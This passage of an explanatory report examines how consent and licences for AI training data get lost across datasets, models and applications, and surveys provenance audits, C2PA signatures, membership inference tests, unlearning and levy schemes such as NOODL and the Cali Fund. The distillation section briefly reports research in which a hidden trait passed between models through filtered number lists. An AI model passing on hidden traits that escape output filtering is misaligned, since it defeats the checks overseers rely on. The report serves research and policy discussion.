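In 16% to 29% of cases, the sites also showed a looser licence than the creator had chosen. Mahari and colleagues think this usually happened because people mistook the licence on a project's software for the licence on its data.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited 3,916 public datasets. Only 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video traced back to at least one source with non-commercial restrictions. Much of the restricted text came from chatbots whose makers forbid using the output to build competitors, and much of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms ban scraping, so these figures don't mean that nearly every author had refused consent.

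The audit also found that organisations in North America and Europe had produced 93% of the text, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video, while those in Africa and South America had produced less than 0.2% of each. It classified each dataset by the headquarters of the organisation that released it, so recordings of Kenyan voices released by a Californian company would count as North American. The figures therefore don't reliably show where the people in the data live.

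*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) followed licences further than earlier audits, through 124,278 chains that each ran from a dataset to a model to an application. In some chains, every item had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use as long as the user keeps the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the datasets in those chains, 96.5% lacked the licence text. Even when a dataset had both the text and the notice, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept its notice.

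In July, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, measured how the type of licence changes in 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Where every item had one, 65% of licence types survived the step from dataset to model and 86% survived the step from model to application. These rates overstate how well stronger conditions carry over, because most of the licences that survived were permissive. Permissive licences reached the application 95% of the time, but every type that imposes stronger conditions did so less than 7% of the time. "Share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts the work to pass on the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains.

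A consent record that lists permitted uses and an end date is much more like the licences that disappear than the ones that survive. These results probably understate the problem for data workers, since their clips also pass through private companies that outsiders cannot audit. But a missing label does not prove a breach, because a developer whose training counts as fair use in the United States may not need to pass on a dataset's licence. The July audit also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

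The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under a licence that allowed almost any use, so a dataset's label can be false. A US court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. That settlement gives developers a strong reason to check where books came from, but nobody has had to pay a comparable sum over a worker's missing consent.

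### Metadata and signed files

Metadata standards would fix the aggregator's problem of mismatched records by giving everyone the same form to fill in. Croissant, the most widely adopted standard for machine learning datasets, works on Hugging Face and Kaggle, and the NeurIPS conference made its responsible-AI section compulsory for dataset papers in 2026. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 602 dataset papers against the standard's 30 fields and found that the average paper had information for 19.2, so authors could fill in much of the form. Robotics papers, the closest to first-person video, had the least, at 17.7. An AI model checked 500 of the papers without human review, so these figures are approximate.

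Those fields describe a dataset as a whole, so they can be used to record how a vendor collected 40,000 clips but not that one woman has withdrawn consent for hers. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 that come closer to a consent record. They include fields for the country the data came from, the countries where companies may process it and where the consent documents are kept. Both standards only organise what a company chooses to enter, and neither can show that the information is true.

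Signed files offer stronger evidence. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a statement about who made the file and how, along with a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed the contents or the statement. A creator can also state whether developers may train AI on the file.

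A valid C2PA signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a statement and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the statement is true. A vendor could sign "the contributor consented" for every tailor in a factory without asking any of them. The signing device can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer showed that one model would sign an image from another source.

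The signature is easier to remove than to forge, because it sits in the file's metadata and ordinary conversion can delete it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a signed AI-generated video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. This test is a better guide to scraped material than to footage like the dosa clip, because data vendors send files in bulk and could easily preserve signatures if a client insisted. Invisible watermarks can help people recover a lost statement, but they slightly alter the recording.

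### Contracts that follow the data

A contract binds only those who agree to it. A vendor can require each buyer to impose the same terms on the next one, but once a company leaves the clause out, later buyers are no longer bound. In a common example from Mahari and colleagues, OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, but somebody who downloads a dataset of that output from a website may never have accepted those terms.

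The dosa maker also has no contract with the client, and she generally cannot sue for breach of someone else's. The EU's standard contractual clauses solve this problem by letting the people in the data enforce them. Under these clauses, a foreign recipient may normally pass the data on abroad only if the next company accepts the same protection. Vendors in India could write similar terms into their contracts without any new law, but clients would have to agree, and few would willingly let thousands of people sue them.

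There are no good figures on how often companies break such terms, because breaches usually come to light by accident, as the voice actors in the Lovo case say happened to them.

### Testing whether a model trained on your data

Someone who suspects a breach can run a membership inference test on the model. Models tend to predict examples from their training data slightly better than similar new ones, and the test looks for that difference. Researchers rate these tests by the chance that a random training example gets a higher score than a random outside example. That chance is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

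Tests for whether a particular text was used in training have performed poorly on the main training data of large language models. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that existing tests barely beat random guessing. In 2025 a team led by Jamie Hayes used a method that needed much more computation, because it trained many models for comparison, and still scored below 0.7 (0.5 is chance) in realistic conditions. The tests do better on data used for fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts a model with a smaller dataset, because each example has more influence.

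Even a fairly good test would produce many false accusations. Suppose it flags 30% of the clips a developer used and 5% of those it did not. If a vendor tests 10,000 clips, of which the developer used 100, the test would flag 30 clips correctly and 495 wrongly.

Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2024 that the ordinary tests cannot serve as proof. Measuring how often a test errs would require a copy of the same model trained without the disputed item, which nobody outside the company can make. They recommend planting a random marker instead. A vendor would generate a million meaningless phrases, pick one at random and hide it in its data. If the finished model assigns that phrase a higher probability than it assigns 99% of the unused ones, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a hundred. The vendor has to plant the marker before selling the data, and a developer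 that cleans its data may remove it.

These tests can also harm the people they are meant to protect. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) presents a way for data owners to detect unauthorised fine-tuning, but warns that its method may also expose private information. If a test shows that a patient's message was in a clinic's training data, it also reveals that she was a patient there. The clearest evidence that a model was trained on someone's material is still that it reproduces the material nearly word for word, as GEMA showed with its song lyrics, but most clips leave no evidence that clear.

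Developers could supply the proof themselves. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes cryptographic proofs of which batches of data went into a fine-tuning run. An inspector could use them to confirm that a developer used only approved data, without taking its word. But the paper calls such verification "hollow without credible claims" about the data, so its value still depends on whether anyone asked the woman in the kitchen for her consent.

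### Mixing, synthetic data and distillation

A consent record can't stay attached to a single clip once the clip has been used to train a model. Each batch of training examples slightly changes many of the same weights, so no part of the finished model belongs to any one clip. A developer could publish the whole list of clips with the model, but that would reveal its suppliers.

Consent is even harder to trace through synthetic data, which a model generates. Suppose the client's model produces 100,000 artificial kitchen scenes and the client sells them to a robot maker in Korea. An accurate record would name the model as the source. The woman's clip influenced the scenes, but she appears in none of them, and the Korean company has no practical way to learn that she exists. This kind of data is growing quickly. Longpre and colleagues found that synthetic text grew from less than 0.1% of the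 volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

Distillation means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The developer of the new model never holds the original data, so it can truthfully say that it collected nothing from anyone in India. It can also do the work in a country where the law requires no information about the older model. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that filtering the outputs can miss traits that pass from one model to another. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists, after which the copy also favoured owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base, so it would not happen in every case of distillation.

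Training on synthetic people has a legitimate use, because it lets a company record fewer real ones. A person who never has to film her kitchen gives no consent that could be lost. But the company still has to train the generator on data from real people.

### Why withdrawal after training is hard

If the woman withdraws her consent after the model has been trained, the reliable way to remove her clip's influence is to retrain the model without it. Developers are very unlikely to retrain a large model for one clip.

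Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that requires less computation. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the developer must know which part holds the clip.

Other methods adjust the finished model until it appears to have forgotten the data. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these on language models. The methods designed to keep the model useful left, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that makes them cheaper to run. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed model could therefore certify a deletion that doesn't hold in the compressed copy a customer uses.

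### Paying people without tracing each item

Some schemes avoid the problem by setting terms for a whole dataset or charging whole companies. They can pay people whose clips nobody can find any more, but they mostly replace the right to refuse with a right to payment.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) sets different terms for users in richer and poorer countries. Researchers at several African centres, including CIPIT, wrote it with creators of African datasets, according to CIPIT's *About NOODL*. Users in developing countries can use the data freely but must share it on the same terms and keep it in developing countries. According to CIPIT's summary, everyone else owes the dataset's creators royalties or some other benefit. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, presents NOODL as a response to open licences that ignore differences in power. A standard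 open licence gives a student in Enugu and a company in Seattle the same rights, although only the company has the computers to profit from the data.

Nobody has to trace individual recordings under NOODL, but the licence still has to stay with the data, and share-alike terms usually don't. The tiers also create an opening for arbitrage. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* defines the favoured recipient partly by citizenship and residence in a developing country, so a company in Seattle might set up a Nairobi subsidiary to qualify. The money goes to whoever released the dataset, and the people who read the sentences aloud depend on the releaser to share it.

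In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, with no right for owners to refuse. In return, developers that sell an AI tool would pay a levy, set as a fixed share of their worldwide revenue, to a new collecting body, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2025). The government would set the rate, and creators could register their works even if they belong to no copyright society (BABL AI, *India Proposes Mandatory AI Training License in Landmark Copyright Overhaul*).

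A charge on revenue has an advantage over ordinary copyright because a developer cannot escape it by moving its computers, as long as India can collect from it. Getty's copyright claim over training failed because the copying happened outside the UK. But according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, the money would go to "registered works only", which leaves out most people who make recordings on a phone. The dosa maker would probably get nothing even if she registered her clip, since vendors usually take the rights to the footage they buy and could claim the royalty themselves.

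The proposal may never become law. *AI Training and Copyright in India* (Intepat) reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and preferred an exception with an opt-out. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court gave a decision in a news agency's case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls it the first Indian decision on AI training and copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge thought that having to license from many sources would make language models uneconomic. One blanket licence would address that concern, though the court differed from the committee's paper.

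### The Cali Fund

Genetics had the same tracing problem before AI did. Under a 2010 treaty, a company that wants a plant sample from another country may have to negotiate with that country and share its profits. But once a laboratory has posted the plant's DNA sequence in a free database, a company anywhere can use it without obtaining a sample. A new medicine may draw on thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and nobody can work out what each contributed.

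Governments therefore gave up on tracing and agreed in 2024 to create the Cali Fund. It asks companies in industries that rely on sequence data, such as drugs and cosmetics, for 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, regardless of which sequences they used. Its designers said it might raise a billion dollars a year. By the end of 2025 it had received a single gift of 1,000 dollars (UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026)). By October 2026 it had collected 7,085 dollars from three companies (The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026)).

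Payment to the fund is voluntary, and a company that pays has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Companies also want assurance that a country will not charge them again under its own law. The drug industry argues that the fund misunderstands how companies use the data. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the industry's international federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

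The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* sets out how a draft decision at the October 2026 biodiversity summit in Armenia would divide the fund's money. Half would go to developing countries and countries in economic transition, under a formula that gives most weight to a country's biodiversity, less to equal shares and least to low income. The other half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund could start paying out on these terms once it held 150 million dollars, about 21,000 times what it had raised.

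Levies can work when companies cannot avoid them. Many European countries charge a small fee on products such as phones and blank discs because nobody can trace what people copy at home, and copyright societies share out the proceeds. The fee is part of the price, so every seller faces it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who would receive money | Who would miss out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
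| NOODL | Users of the dataset outside developing countries | Whoever created the dataset | People in the recordings, unless the creator shares; everyone in data under other terms | Available, but creators have to choose it |
| India's mandatory licence | Developers that sell AI tools | Owners of registered works | Unregistered creators; workers who sold their rights or only labelled data | Proposal |
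| Cali Fund | Companies in industries that use sequence data | Developing countries, Indigenous peoples and local communities | Anyone their governments or institutions overlook | Voluntary and nearly empty |

None of these schemes pays people for labelling images or ranking answers. A levy could, but the sums per person might be small. A 0.1% levy on a developer's revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million. Shared among a million data workers, that is $10 each, or about five hours' pay at the rate Objectways offers for filmed housework. The money could do more if it funded something workers cannot buy alone, such as trauma treatment for those who have labelled violent material.

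A fund for data workers would still need to identify them. It would only have to confirm that someone had worked for a vendor, which a payslip or account history can show, and would not have to trace each clip. Platforms hold many of these account histories, and workers may no longer be able to download theirs after a platform closes their account.
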